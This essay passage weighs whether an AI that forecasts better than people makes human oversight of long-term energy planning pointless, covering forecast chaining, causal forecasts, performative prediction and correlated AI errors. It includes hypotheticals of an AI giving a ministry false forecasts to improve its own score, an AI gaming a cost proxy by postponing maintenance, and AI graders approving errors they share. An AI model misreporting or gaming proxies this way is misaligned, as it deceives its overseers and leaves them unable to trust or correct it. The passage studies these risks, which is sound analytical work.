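The same study tested whether people could extend a short forecast consistently. If a country has a 20% chance of acquiring a nuclear bomb in five years and the risk stays constant, chaining the five-year forecasts gives a 36% chance over ten years (1 − 0.8²) and 67% over 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵). Participants came closer to this formula than to plain addition, which would give 40% and 100%. But most of those who started with a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

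A forecaster's record on short questions is a poor test of their ability on long ones. Suppose a war has a 1% chance each month of cutting a country's gas supply. A forecaster who answers 0% every month has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, where lower is better, and one who knows the risk and answers 1% has 0.0099. No realistic number of monthly forecasts would be enough to tell them apart. Over 120 months, the chance of at least one such war is 70%. If both forecasters extend their monthly answers to the whole decade, the first says 0% and has an expected score of 0.70, while the second says 70% and has 0.21.

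Predicting that nothing will change is usually sensible for short questions, and forecasters learn to do it. In its standard instructions for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. A system that learned to do this from monthly questions would have to give the status quo less weight on a ten-year question.

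Tetlock and colleagues raise a related worry about their best forecasters, whose judgments were closer to the formula for a constant risk. A sudden rise in the risk might therefore hurt their accuracy more, which could mean a trade-off between accuracy over shorter and longer periods. The specialists had also given only a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years, while people with less knowledge of the subject gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but they would have scored worse if one had.

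### Short-term accuracy and estimates of distant risk

The nuclear specialists were more accurate than the non-specialists at 10 and 25 years, but that advantage gives no guidance about nuclear war over a century. The specialists put the chance of such a war at 40%, and the non-specialists at 42%. A later, larger project had a similar problem.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast both near events and catastrophes as far away as 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. A follow-up scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy on those questions had no clear link to their estimate of long-term risk.

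Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions, because the follow-up compared short-term accuracy with long-term estimates, and nobody knows yet how accurate those estimates are. Suppose half of the accurate forecasters say 1% and half say 10%, and the less accurate forecasters split the same way. Short-term accuracy is then unrelated to the estimates. An outsider can't use the forecasters' records to decide whom to believe, but one of the two answers may be far better than the other.

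The opposite finding would not have settled the matter either. If the most accurate forecasters had all given low estimates of extinction risk, they might have done so because they understood the danger better or because they habitually expected little change. That habit would have helped them on most of the short questions whether or not the danger was real.

A real link could also be too weak to detect. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between people's scores. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4, but skill explains only 10% of the variation in measured accuracy. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. With 169 people, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.08 in either direction, so a study of this size could easily miss the link. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about premise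 4. Even so, the minister would not have gotten a clear answer about 2100 by choosing the people with the best recent records.

### Good forecasters and AI progress

The tournament's clearest failure was on AI, where participants underestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems did so in 2025. The superforecasters' good record on other subjects did not prevent this error, and the experts' knowledge of the field only reduced it.

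Forecasts of when AI would match top human forecasters also tended to be too late. By October 2025, Nate Silver, known for forecasting US elections, had predicted that it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two. The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in its benchmark scores with a straight line and got November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It announced likely parity in July 2026, much closer to the straight-line estimate than to Silver's.

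Superforecasters were less far off. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. AI systems drew level within five months but have not clearly pulled ahead, so that forecast could still prove accurate. The forecaster de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, thought they were close. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also wrote in 2026 that she had again underestimated AI capabilities.

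These are selected cases, all about AI, and people who expected too much of AI in other years were also wrong. But the cases show how premise 4 can fail. Someone can be excellent at questions where last year is a good guide to this year and do badly where change is fast and accelerating. The ministry can't avoid the subject, because electricity demand in ten years depends partly on how many data centres AI companies build.

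### How close people are to the ceiling

Even if short-term skill carries over to long questions, the AI can gain a large lead only if the best human forecasts leave enough room for improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan think they don't, at least for geopolitical events.

The recent tie between people and bots is what we would expect if this view is right. The bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then only one more by the summer, as if both had reached the same limit. But the result would look the same if the bots were still improving and happened to be measured as they passed the professionals. The last change was far too small to distinguish from chance, and in the spring the 95% interval for the gap ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. A few more seasons should show whether the bots stay level.

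There is some evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than common benchmarks such as markets and crowd forecasts. On the 57 resolved market questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the markets 0.100, though luck may explain part of the difference. If luck explains none of it, at least a sixth of the markets' error was avoidable. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a Metaculus chart on which, as of May 2026, off-the-shelf AI models were approaching the site's combined crowd forecast but were still well behind its professionals. This suggests that the crowd forecast could also have been more accurate. It is harder to tell whether the professionals could do better, because there is no better human group to compare them with.

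It might seem that forecasters could tell from their own records. If events that they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time, they may feel that they have extracted all there is to know. The 25-year study shows why this is a mistake. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates the cases where the event happened from the cases where it didn't. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had a calibration error of 0.002 and the non-specialists 0.003, so both groups' probabilities matched the actual frequencies very closely. But the specialists' resolution was 0.046, twice the non-specialists' 0.023. The non-specialists could not have learned from their calibration alone that much better forecasts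 were possible.

On borders, the specialists had a resolution of 0.033 and the non-specialists 0.038. Both groups may have found everything anyone could have known in 1997, or both may have missed the same clues. We can't tell which from a tie. The same applies to a tie between professionals and bots, since they read much of the same news and the bots learned from what people have written.

The best achievable accuracy also differs at each horizon, and nobody has measured it at ten years. People may be close to it for next month's events, where they get frequent feedback, and far below it for events a decade away, where they get almost none. In that case, AI could tie with people at one month and still have the potential to do much better at ten years. It is equally possible that very little can be known about most events a decade away, so that even a far more capable forecaster would score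 close to the baseline. The nuclear specialists halved the baseline's error over 25 years, so forecasters can beat the baseline substantially on at least one subject. For power stations, the first ten-year scores of today's AI systems will arrive in 2036, by which time the ministry's programme will be finished.

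## What long-term judgment needs besides prediction

Even if the ministry's AI forecasts year ten better than anyone else, the minister's conclusion still depends on premise 5, that long-term judgment is nothing more than prediction.

Choosing a power programme takes several kinds of work. The ministry needs to know what will happen whatever it does, such as how many people will live in the country. It also needs to know what would happen if it built nuclear plants or wind farms, although it will see only one of those outcomes. Someone has to think of the options and ask useful questions about them, and someone has to decide how many blackouts a cheaper bill is worth. The AI's monthly record comes almost entirely from questions about what will happen.

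### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition turns out to be true, while a causal forecast gives the probability of that outcome if someone makes the condition true. The two probabilities can be very different.

Suppose researchers collect records of 200 decades from many countries and count how many ended with high electricity prices. Half of the decades began with an electricity shortage.

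| Decades that ended with high prices | Built nuclear plants | Did not build |
|---|---|---|
| Power short at the start | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Power plentiful at the start | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All decades | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

High prices were more common in countries that built nuclear plants, so building seems to have raised the risk by 14 percentage points. But whether power was short or plentiful at the start, the risk was 10 points lower in countries that built. The totals mislead because governments mostly built nuclear plants when power was already short. If z is the state of supply at the start, the conditional forecast is

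P(high prices | build) = Σ P(high prices | build, z) × P(z | build) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 42%.

If nothing else influenced both the decision and the prices, the causal forecast is

P(high prices | do(build)) = Σ P(high prices | build, z) × P(z) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 30%,

where "do" marks an action that someone takes regardless of z. The causal forecast for not building is 40%.

Scoring forecasts against events would favour the wrong number for the minister's purpose. In countries that built nuclear plants, a forecaster who always said 42% would have a Brier score of about 0.244, and one who always said 30% would have 0.258. Lower is better, so the 42% forecaster would win the tournament, and a minister who followed the winner's forecasts would reject a programme that lowers prices.

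Experts told Alexander that one possible remedy is to add more variables to the conditional forecast until only the decision differs. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. The forecaster also has to choose the right variables. If governments built plants because of secret warnings about gas supplies, records of public information would not be enough. And comparing only countries with equal supply at the end of the decade would hide the benefit of building, since new plants lower prices by increasing supply.

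The difference matters for forecasts already in use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which leading AI models estimate the risk of disasters. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in six months would be at the high end of its forecast, its estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This increase doesn't show how much a government would reduce the risk by slowing AI development, because rapid progress may also be a sign of fierce competition between companies, which could be dangerous in other ways. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, makes the same distinction in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, where it directs customers to a separate tool if they control the condition themselves.

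### Perfect forecasts that miss the effect of an action

Suppose the monthly price of electricity equals €60 plus the effect of that month's demand, minus the effect of any power the grid operator releases from storage. The operator always releases just enough to cancel the effect of demand, so the price is €60 every month. A forecaster who predicts €60 is always right, and chaining that forecast 120 times gives a perfect forecast of the decade's prices.

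The ministry could also conclude from the records that storage is useless, because the price is the same whether the operator releases a lot of power or none. If it then sold the storage, prices would start to swing with demand. More months of data would not have prevented the mistake, because the operator always released the amount needed to keep the price steady.

The chain rule of probability still holds, but the ministry would be applying it to the wrong process. The rule gives the probability of a history that includes people's actions, and the forecaster has learned how people usually act. A new policy replaces those actions, so the remaining predictions in the chain must be accurate about what follows an action that nobody has taken in those circumstances.

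Chained forecasts can correctly predict the effects of an action if each forecast accounts for whatever influenced past actions, and if the records contain each action in each kind of situation. Researchers can meet these conditions for a robot by having it try random movements, but a country's records mostly contain policies its government thought sensible at the time.

### Testing causal forecasts in a game

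About a year before Alexander's essay of November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. According to Alexander, who gives no figures, the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed to misunderstand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They are working on a new benchmark.

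Causal forecasts are harder to test, because a real country takes only one path. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe how researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point. In two small trials, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games slightly better when they knew about the change.

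In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 when the question included no condition and 0.165 when it included a condition that changed nothing. The score rose to 0.360 when the question included the real change of government, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations, which can't show how common such failures are.

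Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with eleven language models and 475 Freeciv worlds. They made eleven kinds of change, such as adding money or altering a civilisation's attitude to its neighbours, and compared each altered game with an unaltered one. They scored predicted effects as

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) ÷ (total size of the real effects).

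A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the score is 1 − 150 ÷ 100 = −0.5. The model got the direction right but would have scored higher by predicting no effect.

Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in the main setting all eleven had negative scores for predicting the size, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65. GLM-5.3, which was best at forecasting quantities in unaltered games, scored −0.25. Random variation between games can't explain a negative score, because a model could always have predicted no effect. The models overreacted. They changed their forecasts about as much after edits designed to have little or no effect as after real ones.

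Li and colleagues also had four models advise another AI that was playing the game. They compared the plans it made after getting advice with plans it revised on its own.

| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain in game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
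| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Each percentage measures how far a model got from a simple baseline (0%) to the estimated best possible score (100%). Kimi K3 was the best ordinary forecaster but the worst adviser. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most useful advice despite scoring lowest at predicting effects. The advisers rank in the same order for advice as for inferring hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival is, but four advisers are too few to establish a pattern.

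This is the most direct evidence against premise 5, although it comes from a simplified game and doesn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. It also doesn't show that people would do better. Lee and colleagues gave ten people ordinary questions about Freeciv, and the group's combined forecasts were about as accurate as giving every answer equal probability.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

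A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail within a month. If the figure is below 20%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If the figure is 20% or higher, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance of failure is 99%. Either 5% or 99% would be correct if the forecaster published it.

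Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalised this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be a forecasting rule and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to it. The expected error is

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with the outcome z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary forecasting, the distribution of outcomes stays the same whatever the forecaster does. Perdomo and colleagues call a rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the outcomes it produces, so that retraining on those outcomes would not change it. They call a rule performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower expected error after people react. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable rule if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex.

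Both bank forecasts are stable. The expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for publishing 5%, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for publishing 99%. The 99% forecast is therefore performatively optimal even though it ruins the bank, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one with a 5% chance of failing. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point, that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

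Redwood Research imagines AI companies asking a shared forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the prediction comes true. The same could happen to the ministry if its AI predicted delays to the nuclear programme, because lenders might charge more and suppliers might leave, which would cause delays. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. A warning of shortages might persuade investors to build the generators that prevent them, and the forecast would then look bad even though it was useful.

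Problems arise even if only the ministry sees the forecasts. Suppose the AI believes that nuclear plants have a 60% chance of meeting the ministry's price target and wind farms a 10% chance. The ministry will build the programme with the higher forecast and score the AI only on that programme. If the AI reports its real beliefs, the ministry builds nuclear plants and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the AI instead gives nuclear plants a 5% chance and reports its real 10% forecast for wind farms, the ministry builds wind farms and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the AI can expect a better score if it misleads the ministry into building the programme that will probably miss the target.

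Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where people bet on what each option would lead to and an organisation uses the bets to choose one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof that in some of these markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* notes that organisers shut down the market on a policy they reject, because the market's condition can no longer be met. The false 5% forecast for nuclear plants would likewise never be tested.

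*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that choosing partly at random can make honesty the best strategy. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to checking scientific studies. Organisers repeat each study with a fixed probability, such as 5%, and multiply the payoffs by the inverse of that probability. The ministry could likewise build the less promising programme one time in twenty and multiply the AI's penalty by 20 when it did. The false forecast would then raise the AI's expected penalty for nuclear plants from 0.24 to 0.54, whichever programme the ministry was likely to choose. But few ministers would agree to a 5% chance of deliberately building the worse power system, and the AI would still have to wait ten years for its score.

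### Ten years without a score

That wait affects both how developers train the AI and why the ministry trusts it. In the meantime, developers and ministers have to rely on proxies, which they can measure sooner and hope will reflect the final result.

Suppose the ministry puts the AI in charge of its existing power stations and judges it by their running costs, which start at €100 million a quarter. The AI postpones €0.5 million of maintenance in the first quarter, €1 million in the second, and €0.5 million more each quarter after that. Costs fall every quarter for nine years and reach €82 million. By then the AI has saved €333 million by postponing maintenance. If every euro postponed leads to two euros of repairs and replacement power in year ten, the ministry pays €666 million that year on top of the usual €400 million.

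An AI that predicted each quarter's running costs would also have had an excellent record, because costs fell by €0.5 million every time. The ministry could avoid the loss by adding the maintenance backlog to its quarterly measure. But it would have to know that the backlog mattered and roughly how much damage it would cause, which requires a long-range forecast.

A flawed proxy is more dangerous when a system searches for ways to score well on it. Redwood Research gives the example of asking an AI which method of detecting untrustworthy AI systems will work best. If developers judge the methods on systems they have deliberately made untrustworthy, the AI may recommend whichever method does best on those systems, even if it would miss real cases. Recursive forecasting would give the AI earlier scores, but the method still needs a trustworthy measurement at the end.

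The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard shows how much trust in long-term forecasts can rest on proxies. In September 2026, its four models put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, while a panel of experts had given 2% on a similar question. To support using AI forecasts, the institute cites ForecastBench, where most resolved questions have had short horizons. The institute wrote in 2025 that the benchmark covers "only one slice of forecasting ability" because all its questions have yes-or-no answers.

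Results from the strategy game Freeciv give some idea of how well such a proxy might work. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' rankings on forecasts about the game with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210 turns. Real-world scores were therefore a fairly good guide to how models ranked on near forecasts, but were less reliable for distant ones.

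Average accuracy may also hide the errors that matter most in a long commitment. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same game, argues that more capable language models can make worse forecasts in important cases. Models do well by extrapolating real trends but fail when they are too confident that a trend will survive a war or a change of regime. In forecasts 180 turns ahead, the models gave each civilisation's treasury only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, but about half of the treasuries did.

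### How well the defender can reply

A defender of premise 5 can rightly say that, in principle, a good enough predictor would also predict interventions and people's reactions to them. "What will electricity cost if we build nuclear plants?" is a question about the future, and a forecaster who understood how the grid operator used storage would have known the effects of selling that storage.

Some evidence suggests that AI can improve at predicting effects. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when Li and colleagues had it write a program that simulated the game, and giving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next notes on how the game works raised its score by 0.24. Models with higher overall scores on the Freeciv tests also tended to rank higher in real-world forecasting, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95. However, each comparison included only four to six models, and the overall score includes ordinary forecasts.

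However, the reply makes the AI's monthly record much less relevant, because the ministry would need a record of the AI predicting the effects of the ministry's own actions. The ministry could start one by trying new electricity tariffs in randomly chosen districts and comparing the results with the AI's forecasts, but it can't do the same with a national nuclear programme. The bank example also shows that even perfect knowledge of people's reactions may leave the forecaster with a choice. If 5% and 99% would both be accurate, the forecaster needs a reason other than accuracy to publish 5%.

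The defender can also argue that asking good questions is a skill AI can learn. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions and determined the answers several months later. AI can suggest useful options as well. In Freeciv, the best plan scored 2.36 points higher when plans based on the models' advice were added to the playing AI's own. But Li and colleagues found the best plan by trying each one several times from the same saved game, which no ministry can do.

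Writing a clear question is also easier than knowing which question matters. Suppose nuclear plants would be €4 billion better than wind farms if data centres doubled electricity demand, and €2 billion worse if they didn't. If the chance of doubling is 30%, the ministry should choose wind, which is better by €0.2 billion on average. Knowing in advance whether demand will double would let it switch to nuclear in the 30% of cases where that is better, so a perfect forecast of demand is worth 0.3 × €4 billion = €1.2 billion. When a port strike will end is also a clear question, but a perfect forecast of it may be worth nothing to this decision.

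In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding valuable questions about AI risk. The institute asked experts to draw diagrams showing how the answer to one question would change the probability of a given answer to another. An AI could probably learn to do this too, but it would still be a separate skill from answering the questions officials ask each month. The AI would also get little feedback on this skill, since a ministry rarely finds out which question it should have asked ten years earlier.

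Finally, the defender can say that people should supply the values and let the AI do the predicting. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts that wind farms would save each household €60 a year compared with nuclear plants but cause ten more hours of blackouts. Wind is better if avoiding an hour without power is worth less than €6 to a household, and above that nuclear is better. The ministry can't get that figure from a forecast of prices or blackouts, but once it has chosen one, comparing the programmes on these two outcomes takes only prediction and arithmetic.

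Under futarchy, a proposal to make policy through prediction markets, people decide which outcomes they want and the markets predict which policy will achieve them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few people might choose the values built into such a decision, even if everyone else approves those values in a routine vote. Whoever sets the value of an hour without power also has to decide whether that value should be higher for someone who depends on medical equipment at home.

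The reply therefore works for outcomes that people have thought of and agreed how to weigh, but it gives up the claim that judgment is only prediction. Over ten years, the ministry will probably also face outcomes it had not weighed, such as having to flood a valley to store wind power. Even if the AI accurately predicted that most voters would accept losing the valley, the ministry would still have to decide whether that justified moving the people who live there.

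## Who can usefully oversee a better short-term predictor

Someone might usefully oversee an AI because they are more accurate than it on the question at hand, because they make different errors, or because they have the authority to decide what it should aim for. The minister concludes that a weaker predictor has no useful oversight role, but only the first of these reasons requires predicting better than the AI.

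An AI that predicts prices and strikes better than people do may still do worse on other questions. The engineers who inspect a reactor may know better than any outside forecaster how fast its vessel is wearing. They should have the last word on such questions, at least until the AI has their inspection data and a record of using it well. This reason for deferring to them gets weaker as the AI improves, and nobody can measure whose ten-year predictions are more accurate.

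Authority over goals doesn't depend on predictive accuracy. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon is better at predicting how it would go. Likewise, a parliament may decide that avoiding blackouts is worth higher bills, or that it won't flood a valley. But to use this authority, it needs to know how a plan would affect the things it cares about. It can't object to flooding the valley if nobody outside the AI can tell that the plan involves doing so.

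The case for an overseer with different errors is less obvious, but the arithmetic is simple.

### How different the errors must be

Suppose the AI and the analyst both forecast electricity demand in year ten. Neither is biased. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt and the analyst's 1.25, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. If the ministry gives the analyst's forecast a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the error variance of the mix is

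(1 − w)² + 1.25²w² + 2.5ρw(1 − w).

The weight that makes this smallest is

w = (1 − 1.25ρ) ÷ (2.5625 − 2.5ρ),

which is positive only if ρ is below 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the analyst | Error variance with the best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% lower than the AI's | 36% lower |
| 0.2 | 36% | 27% lower | 23% lower |
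| 0.5 | 29% | 11% lower | 5% lower |
| 0.7 | 15% | 2% lower | 8% higher |
| 0.8 | 0% | the same | 14% higher |

So a worse forecaster can improve a better one's forecast, but only with the right weight. Once the correlation between their errors passes about 0.58, averaging the two forecasts is less accurate than using the AI's alone. Above 0.8, the best weight on the analyst is negative. The analyst then tends to err in the same direction as the AI, but by more, so the ministry should move the AI's forecast away from the analyst's. To do this, it would need to know the correlation very precisely.

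How useful the analyst's disagreement is as a warning depends on the correlation between the analyst's errors and the AI's. With the same numbers and normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.5 means the gap between the two forecasts explains 11% of the variance in the AI's error. At 0.8 the gap explains none of it, and the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the analyst disagrees than when the analyst agrees.

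In general, the correlation between their errors has to be below the ratio of the AI's error to the overseer's. An analyst whose errors are twice as large as the AI's needs a correlation below 0.5. A less accurate forecaster can still help more than a more accurate one. Suppose a second AI has errors of 1.05 gigawatts, with a correlation of 0.9 to the first AI's, and a simple economic model has errors of 2 gigawatts, with a correlation of 0.2. Combining the first AI's forecast with the second AI's, using the best weights, reduces the error variance by 1.4%. Combining it with the economic model's reduces the variance by 9%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

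At ten years, unpredictable events such as a war can make both forecasts wrong in the same direction. Suppose such surprises add 9 to both error variances in the example where the correlation was 0.5. The correlation rises to 0.94 and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.97, but the best weight on the analyst is still 29%. Including the analyst now reduces the total error by only 1%, so the ministry would need a very long record to notice the improvement.

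The ministry also has to choose the weights without knowing how accurate anyone is at ten years. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study this problem for a person who knows their own accuracy but not the AI's. If the person did know the AI's accuracy, any new information in its forecasts would help. Without that knowledge, the person can guarantee an improvement only under stricter conditions. Let s be the person's own skill, δ the smallest covariance the AI's forecast could have with the outcome, and γ the largest covariance between the two forecasters' errors. In their basic model, the condition amounts to

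γ < δ × (1 − s).

The ministry can swap the roles and ask whether an analyst of uncertain ability should adjust the AI's forecast. If the AI has a skill of 0.5 and the analyst's δ is 0.1, the analyst should adjust it only if the shared error is below 0.05. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the limit falls to 0.02. If the analyst's forecasts contain some information, the condition is always met when their errors are unrelated to the AI's or tend to go the other way. But to apply the condition, the ministry must know the AI's skill, which it doesn't know for ten-year forecasts.

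### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Another AI is the easiest overseer to obtain. Whether it helps depends on how often two models are wrong in the same way, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured for hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

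Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. A ministry that checks its AI with the best competing model may therefore miss errors that both models make.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. When a stronger model correctly answered a question that the grader got wrong, the grader couldn't give it credit. An AI overseer with these faults would approve the errors it shares with the forecaster and object to some of the forecaster's best answers.

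Adding more AI graders helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, so their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A panel with that correlation could never be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8 independent judges, however many the ministry added.

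Building the judge differently doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and two "decision models", a different kind of judge, graded work against written criteria. Both kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters whose grades counted as correct.

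All of these results come from tests and grading, where a badly written question can lead every model to the same wrong answer. Nobody has measured how AI systems' errors correlate on ten-year forecasts. At a correlation of 0.21, a second forecaster would still be quite useful, as the table above shows.

### When people and AI work together

Human errors might differ more from an AI's, but Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation considerably but did not consistently eliminate it. These shared errors make it harder to guarantee that human oversight will improve the predictions, but it still could.

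*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on combining people with AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, as in the minister's case, adding people made performance 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

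In one experiment, people and an AI tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. So for every 100 reviews, the people who saw the AI's answers rejected about four more correct ones than wrong ones. In another experiment with the same design, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

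This is strong evidence against routinely letting a less accurate person overrule a more accurate system, but weaker evidence that the person has nothing to contribute. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, whereas the calculation above assumes that someone weights the two forecasts correctly. People who were right 55% of the time on a two-way choice also had little information to add, and most of the experiments predate today's language models.

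Pooling the answers without giving a person the final decision seems to work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind because people and AI systems made systematically different errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a similar result by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16. The language models were individually more accurate, but the people were more varied, and mixed groups outperformed both.

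In chess, that advantage did not last. Barak and Edelman recall that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, and the jump in playing strength that followed. They presume that the human would now be superfluous. A partner whose errors are large enough doesn't help, even if those errors correlate only weakly with the program's. But a chess program can play millions of complete games under fixed rules and learn from every result, so chess may be a poor guide to how soon people become superfluous in ten-year planning.

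*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that had a Brier score of 0.1258 on questions from prediction markets, compared with 0.1106 for the market price (lower is better). Although the AI did worse than the market, a combination of their forecasts was more accurate than either alone. An analyst who forecasts less well than an AI might likewise be able to improve the AI's forecasts.

In contrast, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found that no mix of people and AI predicted better than the best AI model alone. They asked managers, investors and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, while the campaigns were still running. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, while the correlations for people ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. If rank correlations behave like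 ordinary ones, even the most accurate person could have improved the model's ranking only if the two rankings had a correlation below about 0.61 (0.45 ÷ 0.74). For the least accurate person, the limit would have been about 0.05.

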